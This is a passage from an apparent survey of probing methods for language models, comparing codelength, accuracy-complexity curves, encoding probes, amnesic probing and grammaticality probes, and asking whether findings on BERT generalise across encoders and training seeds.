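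Part of the gap between real and random tags is expected, because real tags follow patterns that random ones lack and would be easier to learn from almost any sensible word vectors. Comparing different vectors on the same task is more informative. The first contextual layer needs fewer bits than the second for real tags (96 versus 115), but the second has higher selectivity. A layer can gain selectivity just by losing information about which word it represents, so codelength seems the better guide here to which layer makes part of speech easier to learn.

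Codelength was also more stable than accuracy. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on the input vectors. Accuracy was misleading about which task was real in eight of them, while codelength was right in all ten. When they changed only the probe's random seed, the ranking of the two contextual layers sometimes changed under accuracy but never under codelength.

The most relevant comparison for premise 3 is with an untrained encoder. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained input vectors and randomised everything above them. The table gives results for the first contextual layer, again as online code lengths in thousands of bits.

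| Task | Accuracy, trained | Accuracy, untrained | Codelength, trained | Codelength, untrained | Codelength, input vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8 | 95.7 | 192 | 294 | 462 |
| Type of phrase | 86.4 | 77.6 | 570 | 1,081 | 1,149 |
| Dependency relation | 94.0 | 90.3 | 74 | 106 | 175 |
| Semantic role | 91.9 | 84.4 | 212 | 365 | 381 |
| Coreference | 92.9 | 90.7 | 51 | 65 | 60 |

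Encoding the labels takes 27% to 90% more bits with the untrained encoder than with the trained one. Training therefore made all five properties easier to learn from the vectors, even if both encoders preserve the whole sentence. This is good evidence for premise 3 in ELMo's case. The contrast between codelength and accuracy is smaller than it looks. On part of speech, the accuracies differ by only 2.1 points, but the error rate is almost twice as high with the untrained encoder (4.3% versus 2.2%).

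Codelengths are comparable only for the same labels and the same kind of probe. They grow with the number of labels, so a codelength for one dataset means little beside a codelength for another. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, avoid this problem by measuring the saving per label after the probe has seen N examples:

saving after N examples = cost per label without the vectors − cost per label with them

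Both had co-written the paper that equated probing with mutual information, and they wrote that it had not properly accounted for finite data. They calculated the saving for training sets from a single example to the whole collection. For part of speech in English, random static vectors started far behind fastText but slowly approached it as the data grew. This fits the theory, since both kinds of vector identify the word and so contain the same information.

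An encoder can make a property easier to learn from a large training set but harder to learn from a small one. With few examples of English dependency relations, probes trained on vectors from BERT and its relatives overfitted and predicted worse than a baseline that used only the frequency of each label. FastText vectors still improved on that baseline. Kunz and Kuhlmann had similarly found that BERT's input vectors beat its middle layers when examples were scarce.

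### Accuracy against complexity

Researchers can plot a probe's accuracy against its complexity instead of combining the two into one number. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) train many probes on the same vectors and keep those that no other probe beats on both accuracy and complexity. These probes form a curve showing the best accuracy available at each level of complexity.

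They argue that choosing a probe for accuracy alone or simplicity alone leads to absurd results. Choosing the most accurate probe amounts to building the best possible tagger, which reveals little about the encoder. Choosing the simplest favours vectors that merely identify the word, because a very simple probe can use little else.

Pimentel and colleagues measured the complexity of linear probes by the size of the weight matrix, or by the number of independent directions it can use. For networks with up to five intermediate layers, they shuffled the labels and checked how well a probe of the same design could memorise them. The choice of measure affects the result. They make a similar objection to codes that transmit the probe's parameters, because the length of such a code depends on which parameter values one assumes in advance to be likely.

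Linear probes predicted part of speech in Basque, Finnish and Turkish more accurately from fastText or plain word identities than from multilingual BERT at every level of complexity, measured by the size of the probe's matrix. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the task. Looking up each word's label in the training data already gives 86% accuracy for English parts of speech and 68% for dependency relations, so context can add little.

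They therefore tried full parsing, in which the probe has to find every word's head. The table gives the area under each curve, where higher is better. Complexity here means the probe's ability to memorise shuffled labels.

| Language | Random vectors, one per word | fastText | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Finnish | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Basque | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
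| Turkish | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Marathi | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

On harder tasks, BERT clearly outperforms static vectors in English, Finnish and Basque, but not in Marathi, which has very little annotated data. The earlier finding that BERT barely improves on static vectors was therefore partly a result of easy tasks. Pimentel and Cotterell later argued that harder tasks are unnecessary, because even part of speech is difficult to predict when the probe gets few examples.

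### Predicting the vector from the grammar

All these measures show how well a probe can predict a property from the vectors, but not how much of each vector the property accounts for. If one of the 768 numbers in a BERT-base vector recorded a verb's tense and the rest had nothing to do with tense, a probe could predict tense perfectly from that one number.

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reverse the direction of probing. Their "encoding probe" is a linear regression that predicts the encoder's vector for a word from a description of that word. They measure the unexplained variance, the share of the variation in the vectors that the regression fails to predict. They then remove one group of features from the description, refit the regression and measure how much this share rises. The rise is what that group contributed beyond all the others.

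For BERT-base, Shen and colleagues used about 180,000 tokens from audiobook transcripts. The syntactic features included part of speech, dependency relation and tree depth, and fastText vectors represented the words themselves. At every layer, removing the fastText vectors increased the unexplained variance more than removing the syntactic features did. Removing the syntactic features also increased it, so they contributed something that word identity did not. Shen and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that probes recover syntax only because words correlate with grammatical categories.

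That conclusion is probably right, but the syntactic group also included the word's position in the sentence and the sentence's length. BERT's input vectors include position, so position would explain some of the variation even if BERT encoded no grammar. The ranking of words above syntax is also uncertain because, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge, a group's contribution depends on how many features it has and how rich they are.

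Their experiments on speech show how much the results can differ between predicting features from a layer and reconstructing the layer from features. After a speech model was trained further to identify speakers, an ordinary probe could still recognise speech sounds from its top layers well above the baseline. Yet removing the phonetic features barely affected the reconstruction of those layers, which depended almost entirely on the speaker.

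### Choosing a measure

The appropriate measure of a representation depends on the claim being made about it. Belinkov thinks that absolute claims about the quality of representations are hard to defend, but that better measures allow relative claims, such as that a property is easier to extract from one encoder than from another.

| Question | Suitable measure | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
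| Do the vectors contain the information at all? | Mutual information, estimated with the strongest probe | The answer is almost always yes, even for untrained encoders |
| How much can a particular kind of reader extract? | Usable information | The set of probes allowed |
| How quickly can a probe learn the property? | Online codelength, or the saving after N examples | The probe's design and the amount of labelled data |
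| How simple can an accurate probe be? | Curve of accuracy against complexity | The definition of complexity |
| How much of the vector does the property account for? | Encoding probe | The features included and how they are represented |

Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues (2021), in *Does My Representation Capture X?*, recommend comparing encoders on vectors of the same length where possible, since shorter vectors may reach their best accuracy with simpler probes and so appear better than they are. BERT-base and BERT-large produce vectors of different lengths. For such pairs, it is more practical to follow their other advice, which is to test a wide range of probe complexities and put more trust in a difference that holds across all of them.

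## Information that is encoded and information that is used

Premise 4 is that an encoder uses a property when it makes its own predictions. A probe can't test this, because it reads the vectors without changing what the encoder does with them.

### Networks that encode what they don't need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) built a training set in which verb tense was useless for the task. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. From about 393,000 sentence pairs, they kept the roughly 70,000 in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so knowing the tense could not help a network choose an answer. They trained one network on these pairs and another on an equally large sample of the whole collection, then probed both for tense on new sentences. They did the same for the number (singular or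 plural) of the subject and of the object.

The table gives the probe's accuracy for one of their networks, an LSTM whose vectors they averaged over the sentence. Guessing would give 50%.

| Property | Property varied in training | Property constant in training | Varied, random starting word vectors | Constant, random starting word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
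| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Making the property useless for the task barely changed the probe's scores. Accuracy fell sharply when Ravichander and colleagues initialized the networks with random word vectors instead of pretrained static ones, so much of the information came from the pretrained vectors. Even with random vectors, the probe did better than guessing, and it did equally well whether or not the property was useful.

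In a simpler experiment, they trained networks to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted a *c* at random into half of the strings, which did not affect the answer. A probe could still detect the *c* well above chance. With smaller vectors, the probe did worse but the network's accuracy on its own task stayed the same. This suggests that networks keep irrelevant information when their vectors are large enough to hold it.

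The experiments used older networks, not transformers. The automatic tense filter's labels matched those of the probing benchmark in only 89% of cases, so some other tenses probably remained in the training pairs. BERT is also trained differently: it predicts hidden words, and almost any grammatical property can help to predict some of them. The experiments show that a network can encode information without using it, but they don't show that BERT's grammatical information is unused.

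### Deleting a property from BERT

A more direct test is to remove the property from BERT's vectors and see whether its predictions get worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT-base:

1. Hide a word in a sentence and take BERT's final vector at the gap.
2. Train a linear classifier to predict the property, such as the hidden word's part of speech, from such vectors. The classifier's weights pick out directions in the space of vectors that are informative about the property.
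3. Project those directions out of every vector. For a single direction w of length 1, the new vector is h′ = h − (w·h)w, which has no component along w, so the classifier can no longer use it.
4. Train a new classifier on the result and repeat, until a linear classifier does hardly better than always choosing the most common label.
5. Pass the cleaned vectors to BERT's word-prediction step and count how often it still finds the hidden word.
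6. For comparison, remove the same number of random directions from the original vectors.

The comparison matters because deleting enough of any vector will damage predictions. If deleting random directions does as much harm, the experiment gives no evidence that BERT used the property. All figures in the table except the number of directions are percentages.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Words found: intact vectors | Words found: random directions removed | Words found: property removed |
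|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency relation | 820 | 71.2 | 11.4 | 57.0 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 675 | 78.3 | 13.2 | 57.0 | 24.7 | 6.0 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 240 | 84.4 | 31.8 | 57.0 | 54.6 | 33.3 |
| Type of named entity | 95 | 90.7 | 86.1 | 57.7 | 56.9 | 48.4 |
| Start of a phrase | 35 | 85.5 | 59.3 | 57.7 | 57.5 | 56.9 |
| End of a phrase | 52 | 83.2 | 58.5 | 57.7 | 57.3 | 56.2 |

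The clearest evidence of use is for the 12 coarse parts of speech. Removing the directions that encode them lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy by about 24 points, whereas removing the same number of random directions lowered it by about 2. The errors were also consistent with a loss of part-of-speech information. Accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners and from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In some sentences BERT now predicted *rotate* in place of *and*, or *final* in place of *a*. At about 12,700 places that called for a determiner, a conjunction or punctuation, it predicted a noun or verb 3,982 times, compared with 200 times before.

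The experiment is inconclusive for dependency relations, because so little of the vector remained that random removal did just as much damage. The count of 820 exceeds the vectors' 768 dimensions because each round counts one direction per label, and these directions overlap. Elazar and colleagues nevertheless conclude that dependency information is important for word prediction, based on a version in which BERT could see the word it had to predict. Accuracy in that version fell from 94.1% to 7.1%, compared with 12.3% after random removal. That difference is small after the loss of 738 directions, and the version with hidden words is closer to how BERT was trained.

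By contrast, a probe finds phrase boundaries easily, but removing them lowers BERT's score by at most 1.5 points. Across the six properties in the version with visible words, Elazar and colleagues found a rank correlation of only about 0.09 between probe accuracy and the effect of removal. Six properties are too few to establish much, especially when the number of deleted directions varies widely. The phrase-boundary result is better evidence that a probe can find information that BERT's last step hardly uses.

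BERT might still use phrase boundaries earlier. When Elazar and colleagues removed a property from an intermediate layer and then ran the remaining layers, phrase boundaries mattered most in layers 5 to 7. Coarse part of speech mattered most around layer 3 and again at layer 12, although probes could extract it accurately only towards the last layers. The layer where a probe does best may therefore not be the layer where BERT relies on the property, which weakens attempts to infer the order of BERT's processing from probe scores.

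### What deletion can miss or damage

Amnesic probing depends on a probe to find the right directions. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a linear probe may find the wrong ones even when some of the numbers in each vector record only the property and are enough to predict it perfectly. The probe may also use other numbers that are correlated with the property, because its training favours the widest possible gap between the two classes, and these can widen that gap without improving accuracy.

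One of their illustrations uses vectors of two numbers, the first for a person's profession and the second for gender. A classifier decides between two professions from the sign of the first number alone, so deleting the second number would not affect its decisions. Two people with the same profession have the vectors (0.2, 1) and (0.2, −1). If profession and gender are correlated in the probe's training data, the gender probe might learn the slanted direction (0.6, 0.8). Projecting that direction out turns the vectors into roughly (−0.35, 0.26) and (0.61, −0.46). The first numbers now have opposite signs, so the classifier, which previously ignored gender, assigns the two people different professions because of it.

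Kumar and colleagues also tested this on real text. They used RoBERTa to train a classifier to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, with training data chosen so that the classifier could not learn to rely on negation words such as *never*. Deleting the "negation" directions should therefore not have affected its accuracy, but accuracy eventually fell to chance whenever negation was correlated with contradiction in the data used for the deletion. A researcher using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifier used negation.

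Ravfogel, who co-wrote the amnesic probing paper, replied in an online discussion that such cases certainly exist but that the methods work in practice, and that researchers can test how robust the deleted directions are. Elazar and colleagues had included one such check. After deleting a property, they gave BERT the correct label as an extra input and retrained the prediction step. If accuracy recovered, they concluded that the deletion had removed little else of importance. With coarse part of speech restored, accuracy rose to 66.5%, well above the original 57.0%. But the original BERT was never given the true part of speech of the hidden word, so the gain could conceal the loss of other information. The results on determiners and conjunctions are more convincing evidence that the deletion removed part of speech specifically, because a general loss of information would not obviously make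 BERT predict nouns and verbs in place of function words.

Deletion can also remove too little. When Elazar and colleagues deleted coarse part of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers recovered most of it. In *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023) think this is probably because BERT also encodes such properties non-linearly, and a linear method can't remove that encoding. Later layers could presumably also work out the part of speech again from the word and its neighbours.

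Davies and colleagues propose changing the property instead of deleting it. They train a probe, which may be non-linear, adjust a vector slightly until the probe's output changes to a different value, and then run the remaining layers of BERT or RoBERTa on the altered vector. This allows more specific predictions than deletion, where one can predict only that something will get worse. For example, if BERT uses the subject's number, changing *farmer* from singular to plural in its vectors should make *smile* more likely than *smiles*. Their own experiments concerned relations between word meanings, such as a laser being a device. For syntax, Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Tucker, Qian and Levy altered vectors using probes. The alterations could change behaviour in predictable ways, but not consistently across models or probes. Kumar and colleagues' objection also still applies,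 because if the probe relies on a correlated feature, the change will alter that feature too.

### Do models with clearer trees choose better sentences?

Agarwal and colleagues tested the link between structure and behaviour without altering any vectors. If models rely on syntax trees to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, a model whose trees are easier to recover might also do better on BLiMP's minimal pairs. Their 32 models are 21 decoders, seven encoders and four encoder-decoders, with 14 million to 8 billion parameters.

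They trained three syntactic probes on newspaper sentences. One was Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, and another was a variant that may only rotate the vectors and rescale their dimensions. The third predicts each word's head, so it also has to get the direction of each link right. To reduce the influence of word meaning, they first subtracted each word's input vector from its vector at the layer under study. They then applied the probes to the grammatical sentences in BLiMP and fitted a straight line across the models:

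BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × probe score + error

Models with better vectors overall could get higher scores on both, even if syntax played no role. To control for this, Agarwal and colleagues added a probe that predicts the distance between two words in a set of static word vectors. It compares only words with the same part of speech, so that it doesn't indirectly pick up differences in part of speech.

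| Probe | Slope β₁ | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Rotating and rescaling | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head of each word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |
| Control, same layers as structural | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.032 |

The slope of 0.133 means that a model scoring 10 points higher on the structural probe tends to score 1.3 points higher on BLiMP. Adjusted R² is the share of the variation in BLiMP accuracy that the line explains, corrected for chance, which can make it negative. Here it is about 5%, and scores from the control probe, which doesn't predict any syntax, explain nearly as much.

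Agarwal and colleagues conclude that how well linear probes recover syntax "does not at all predict" performance on such tests. The regressions alone don't support such a strong claim. With 32 models, the structural probe's result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, with a 95% interval from about −0.07 to 0.57, so there could be no relationship or a fairly substantial one. Many of the models also belong to the same families, such as GPT-2 or Llama, so they provide less independent evidence than 32 unrelated models would.

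Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the models' BLiMP scores were too close together for the head probe to show any predictive power. A narrow range of scores makes a correlation harder to detect. The BLiMP scores of decoders and encoders are also not fully comparable. Three of the seven encoders are versions of ELECTRA that learned to detect replaced words rather than predict hidden ones, so their scores based on hidden words are hard to interpret.

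When Agarwal and colleagues analysed BLiMP's grammatical phenomena separately, only one gave a significant result. For agreement between a pronoun like *themselves* and its noun, the structural probe predicted accuracy with an adjusted R² of 0.268 (p = 0.019 after correction for testing 13 phenomena), and the rotating version reached 0.364. They suspect a coincidence, because the control probe predicted accuracy on irregular verb forms about as well (0.299), though it should be irrelevant to them. But the control probe did not predict accuracy on pronoun agreement, and the structural probe's result remained significant with both probes in the regression. The relationship may therefore be real, although the head probe did not show it.

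### Parsing and choosing are different tasks

Comparing results within each model avoids the problem of a narrow range across models. For four of BLiMP's hardest sets, Agarwal and colleagues identified the dependency link that seems most relevant to the choice. In *The prints of every vase aggravate Nina*, the link connects *prints* to *aggravate*, since a model that linked the verb to *vase* would prefer *aggravates*. They checked whether the structural probe found the link in the same sentences where the model chose correctly. In three of the four sets, the two outcomes matched only 40% to 60% of the time for most models.

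The match rate expected by chance depends on how often the probe and the model each succeed. If the probe finds the link in half of the sentences and its successes are unrelated to the model's, the two will match half the time, however accurate the model is. If each succeeds 80% of the time, they should match in 68% of sentences by chance. A match rate of 40% to 60% is therefore no evidence of a connection, and it would be below chance if the model and probe both did well.

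They also compared whole trees, testing in each of BLiMP's 67 sets whether the probe recovered more of the tree in sentences from pairs that the model got right. It did so for at least five models in only eight sets. However, the sentences in each set come from a single template and have similar trees, so the scores may again vary too little to be very informative.

These results are better evidence of a disconnect than the regressions, but they still don't show that models ignore syntactic structure. *The cats annoy Tim* and *The cats annoys Tim* have the same dependency tree, so even a perfect parse wouldn't distinguish them. A model also has to register that *cats* is plural and *annoys* is singular, and it might encode the tree well but miss one of these. It might also succeed without the tree by matching the verb to the nearest noun, in any sentence where that noun is the subject. Overall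 tree recovery and success on minimal pairs could therefore be nearly unrelated even if models used the link between subject and verb whenever they needed it. Testing whether they use it would require changing that link in the vectors, which Agarwal and colleagues did not attempt.

They are more justified in advising researchers not to treat a good syntactic probe score as a measure of grammatical ability. They also call behavioural tests such as BLiMP the gold standard for assessing a model's syntactic knowledge, but two studies from 2026 complicate that advice.

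### Probes that detect ungrammatical sentences

Both studies trained probes to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, which is much closer to what BLiMP tests than looking for trees is. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged a copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They trained a linear probe to tell the originals from the damaged copies, using a single vector from the end of each sentence. They then tested it on BLiMP and other sentence collections, where the errors are much subtler.

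For six decoders with 1 to 9 billion parameters, the probe identified the grammatical sentence in about 80% to 88% of BLiMP pairs, while the models' own probabilities did so in 75% to 80%. The probe's lead ranged from almost nothing to 13 points. This lead was clearer when Wang and colleagues compared sentences from different pairs. A random grammatical sentence outscored a random ungrammatical one 71% to 79% of the time with the probe, but 58% to 62% of the time with probabilities, even when these were corrected for sentence length.

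Comparing unrelated sentences puts probabilities at a disadvantage, because they also reflect how common the words are and how plausible the event is. A grammatical sentence about something strange can be less probable than one with a common mistake. As one would expect, probabilities did better than the probe at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones, such as *The actor won the award* from *The actor won the battle*. Probabilities also did better in all six models on two of BLiMP's own phenomena, pronoun agreement and ellipsis (the omission of repeated words).

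*Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models* (Li and Kim, 2026) tested a still simpler probe on 25 decoders with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. The probe's only direction is the difference between the average vector of grammatical sentences and that of ungrammatical ones. Li and Kim built it mainly from example sentences in linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested it on BLiMP. On minimal pairs, its accuracy ranged from 13.4 points below that of the model's probabilities to 6.9 points above. It was far lower in small models and higher only in some of the larger ones. Unlike Wang and colleagues, Li and Kim always used the last layer, which may partly explain their lower scores.

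To test whether the probe was only detecting improbable sentences, they trained it on unusually improbable grammatical sentences and unusually probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that relied on probability should have failed on new sentences, but accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model.

Some decoders therefore hold information about grammaticality that their probabilities don't fully reflect. BLiMP accuracy directly measures which sentence a model gives higher probability, but it can underestimate what the model's vectors contain. This doesn't contradict Agarwal and colleagues' regressions, because a probe for grammaticality and a probe for trees detect different things. Li and Kim say that they have not yet established a link between the direction they found and the models' representations of syntactic structure. These results also don't show that the models use that direction,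 because the information that lets a probe outperform a model's own choices may not affect those choices.

All the models in the two 2026 studies are decoders, as are two thirds of those in Agarwal and colleagues' comparison, so the results may not carry over to encoders. In a decoder, the vector at the end of a sentence is the first that can reflect the whole sentence, whereas an encoder can spread information about the whole sentence over all its tokens. The most direct evidence here that an encoder uses a grammatical property comes from deleting part-of-speech information in a single model, BERT-base.

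## Why results from similar encoders may not hold for others

A probe trained on BERT provides evidence, at best, only about BERT. Extending its result to other encoders requires premise 5, that the encoders tested are representative of encoders in general. In 2020 Xia and colleagues raised the concern that "these encoders are all trained on similar data and have similar sizes". They asked for probing studies that vary the amount and domain of the training text and the size of the model. They added that developers could help by releasing data-ablated versions of their models, copies retrained with part of the text removed or altered.

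The main encoders of the time were similar, though not identical, in size and training text. They had between about 94 and 340 million parameters, and although RoBERTa learned from about ten times as much text as BERT, its text included everything in BERT's. Xia and colleagues knew of no work that probed otherwise identical models trained on progressively less text, and of no comprehensive study that left out chosen parts of the text. They had some reason to expect the text to matter, because Raffel and colleagues had found that training on web pages, news or encyclopedia articles led to strikingly different results on certain tests.

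They also wrote, "We are overinvesting in BERT", and recommended comparing more models, including simpler ones, to explain how and why a model picks up a particular piece of knowledge. For example, such comparisons could show how many parameters a transformer needs before it outperforms ELMo, or even a system of hand-written rules.

### How concentrated the research is

Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, measured this concentration for research on syntax. They screened 636 articles that appeared by the end of July 2025 and kept the 337 that tested transformers for syntactic knowledge. They counted each model once per study, treating versions such as BERT-base and BERT-large as one model, which gave 609 entries for 54 models.

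| What they counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Results that concern BERT | 30% |
| Results that concern BERT or one of its variants | 58% |
| Results that concern BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa or multilingual BERT | 62% |
| Studies that use only monolingual models, mostly English | 66% |
| Studies that test only English | 69% |

If the 30% refers to the 609 entries, about 180 of the 337 articles, or more than half, tested BERT. The counting rule also obscures some of what worried Xia and colleagues. It merges model sizes, so the count can't show how often researchers compared a small model with a large one. It also counts models by name, so two encoders trained on the same text count as two.

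Most early probing studies examined encoders, but recent ones have mostly examined decoders. The total number of studies peaked in 2022. Studies of encoders and other bidirectional models fell from 27 that year to 11 in 2023, which Graichen and colleagues connect with Belinkov's criticisms of probing. They see the field moving towards a broader choice of models, but much of the probing evidence on encoders still comes from the years when BERT was the usual subject.

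### What agreement among similar encoders is worth

Of the 147 studies in the review that used probes, 85% reported recovering syntactic information. Graichen and colleagues note that journals and conferences may favour positive results. Even without that bias, the studies would not be independent confirmations. Suppose that encyclopedia articles, with their long and carefully edited sentences, make some property unusually easy to learn. Every encoder trained on Wikipedia would benefit, so positive results from twenty of them would all reflect the same advantage in the training data.

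A standard formula from survey statistics gives an idea of how much this matters. Let ρ be the share of the variation among encoders in general that comes from things the tested encoders have in common, such as their text. Then n tested encoders are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ were 0.8, ten encoders would be worth 10/8.2, or about 1.2, and no number of them would be worth more than 1.25. The 0.8 is invented. To estimate the real value one would need the varied encoders that Xia and colleagues asked for.

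A defender of premise 5 can reply that the encoders differ from one another. For instance, BERT learned to predict hidden words, while ELECTRA learned to detect replaced ones. A property found in both probably doesn't depend on one particular training task.

Alajrami and Aletras (2022), in *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn*, tested this reply directly. They trained BERT-style encoders of three sizes on the same books and Wikipedia articles, using five tasks. The first two were predicting hidden words and spotting words that had been shuffled or replaced. The third was predicting only the first letter of a hidden word. The fourth was predicting a number from 0 to 4 calculated from the character codes of the word's letters. In the fifth, the number was random, so there was nothing to learn.

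They then trained probes with a hidden layer on the vector of the marker at the start of each sentence, using nine of Conneau and colleagues' tasks. The table gives accuracy on two of these tasks, detecting whether the object is singular or plural and detecting whether two neighbouring words have been swapped.

| Pretraining task | Object number, 12 layers | Object number, 8 layers | Swapped words, 12 layers | Swapped words, 8 layers |
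|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden words | 83.8 | 83.7 | 86.5 | 80.8 |
| Shuffled or replaced words | 84.5 | 81.9 | 91.3 | 84.6 |
| First letter | 86.4 | 83.1 | 85.0 | 80.3 |
| Number from letter codes | 84.7 | 83.9 | 82.7 | 80.0 |
| Random number | 70.3 | 85.7 | 68.9 | 74.2 |

The first four tasks support the reply, at least for object number, where their scores are within 3 points of each other at both sizes. But with eight layers, the encoder trained on random numbers (last row) has the highest score for object number. It can't have learned about objects from labels that contain no information, so part of the agreement may come from the probe, which was trained on 100,000 labelled sentences. An untrained 12-layer BERT scores only 63.7 on object number, but Alajrami and Aletras give no such baseline for eight layers. Agreement across training tasks is therefore weaker evidence than it seems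 that each encoder learned the property in pretraining.

The encoders were all trained on the same text, so their agreement also doesn't show how the training text affects the results. Alajrami and Aletras speculate that the text and the size of the model matter more than the pretraining task, but their results on size are mixed. For encoders that predict hidden words, going from 4 layers to 12 raises accuracy by 0.3 points on object number and by 8.2 points on swapped words.

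Encoders can also have similar overall scores but hold information in different layers. *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2021) compared the base versions of BERT, ELECTRA and XLNet, which learns to predict the words of a text in shuffled order. Edge probes for dependency relations scored 94.2, 94.8 and 93.9 respectively. Fayyaz and colleagues then used codelength to measure how easily a probe could learn each of five properties from each layer. The information was concentrated in earlier layers in XLNet than in BERT, and in deeper layers in ELECTRA.

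Their explanation for ELECTRA is that it needs information about context right up to its last layers to detect replaced words, whereas BERT's last layers have to turn their vectors back into guesses at particular words. This is plausible, but XLNet also has to predict words, and both its architecture and its task differ from BERT's, so its earlier peak could have several causes. Dependency relations are easy to recover from all three encoders, but the layers where they are easiest to recover in BERT can't be assumed to be the best ones in the other two.

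Fayyaz and colleagues also found a problem with comparing layers by the weights a probe uses to mix them, one of the methods behind the claim that BERT follows the order of older language software. The numbers in XLNet's input vectors are much smaller than those in its later layers, so a probe may give the input layer a large weight just to bring its vectors up to scale. An earlier study had concluded from such weights that XLNet relies heavily on its input layer for coreference. The method works tolerably for BERT because its vectors have similar sizes at every layer, but it can mislead when applied to other encoders.

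### Why comparing BERT with RoBERTa doesn't isolate a cause

RoBERTa-base scores 1.2 points higher than BERT-base on BLiMP with the original scoring method. This gap is the combined effect of at least six changes to BERT's recipe, including more training text. The extra text might have added 2 points while the other changes took away 0.8, or it might have contributed nothing.

Adding more published encoders to a comparison helps only if they combine features such as the amount of training text and vocabulary size in different ways. If every encoder trained on more text also has a larger vocabulary, adding encoders can't separate the two effects. BERT-base and BERT-large allow a more controlled comparison because they share their training text and tasks, but BERT-large has both more layers and longer vectors, so the comparison can't show which of these differences matters.

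The same difficulty affects conclusions drawn from the literature as a whole. Graichen and colleagues fitted a regression to 134 average BLiMP scores and found that decoders scored about 9 points lower than encoders, after allowing for the amount of training text. But their collection has no encoders with more than a billion parameters or more than 30 billion tokens of training text. They therefore can't tell whether the encoders' advantage continues at larger scales, and the largest models in the collection don't show how size affects encoders.

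Separating causes requires models trained for that purpose. One example is Ettin, a set of paired encoders and decoders from Weller and colleagues. Another is the MiniBERTas, RoBERTa-style encoders that differ mainly in how much text they were trained on.

### The same recipe with different seeds

Even two encoders with the same architecture, text and training task differ, because training involves chance. A number called the seed sets the starting weights and the order of the training texts. To measure the effect of the seed, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, trained BERT-base 25 times with different seeds. They distinguish an artifact, which is one trained network, from the procedure that produced it. Nearly all early probing results for "BERT" concern a single artifact.

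The original BERT model may not be typical. On a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia articles, it scored below all 25 models that Sellam and colleagues trained, and on recognising duplicate questions it scored above all of them. Not all of the difference is due to chance, because they could not obtain BERT's exact training text and trained for twice as many steps. With the original number of steps, their models matched BERT on the first benchmark but scored lower on several others, and they found no single setting that matched it on every benchmark.

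The seed affects some test results much more than others. Sellam and colleagues trained a classifier on each encoder's frozen vectors to decide which person a pronoun refers to. Accuracy hardly varied between encoders (62.6% ± 1.2 points). They also measured gender bias as the correlation, across 60 occupations, between the classifier's preference for male or female pronouns and the actual proportions of men and women in those jobs. This correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7, so a researcher who tested only one encoder might have reported almost no bias or a strong one, depending on the seed.

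Some of that range comes from training the classifier, which also involves chance. Sellam and colleagues trained five classifiers per encoder and averaged their results. These averages had a standard deviation of 0.11. When they instead averaged random groups of five classifiers, regardless of encoder, the standard deviation was 0.05. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the classifiers account for at most about a fifth of the variance, and the encoders for the rest.

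Differences between seeds also grow when the test material is unlike the training material. Sellam and colleagues trained the 25 encoders further to decide whether one sentence follows from another. On ordinary test sentences, models from different seeds gave the same answer 90.1% of the time. Agreement fell to 81.9% on pairs that share many words but where the second sentence does not follow from the first, such as *The guide was followed by the traveler* and *The guide followed the traveler*. Accuracy on these pairs varied by nearly 20 points across seeds. A model has to attend to structure to get them right, so other tests of grammar that use unusual sentences may also depend on the seed. However, this further training changed the encoders' weights, which training a probe does not do.

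Ordinary grammatical tests seem more stable. In *Probing What Different NLP Tasks Teach Machines about Function Word Comprehension* (2019), probe accuracy had an average standard deviation of about 1 point across five sets of random weights, though these encoders had no pretraining. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) uses thousands of sets of minimal pairs to compare language models trained with three seeds. The median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.02 on a rescaled accuracy measure, which is about 1 percentage point when accuracy is well above chance. In a tenth of cases, the gap was at least 0.16, or about 8 points.

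The largest study of probes across seeds, *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), used decoders. It covered ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, all trained on the same collection of English documents. Probes for parts of speech, dependency relations and five other properties gave similar results across seeds. But two of the ten runs at the largest size went wrong partway through training and ended with unusually low accuracy on general tests. A researcher who trained only one model of that size would have had a one in five chance of getting a run like these, and might have concluded that size helps less than it does.

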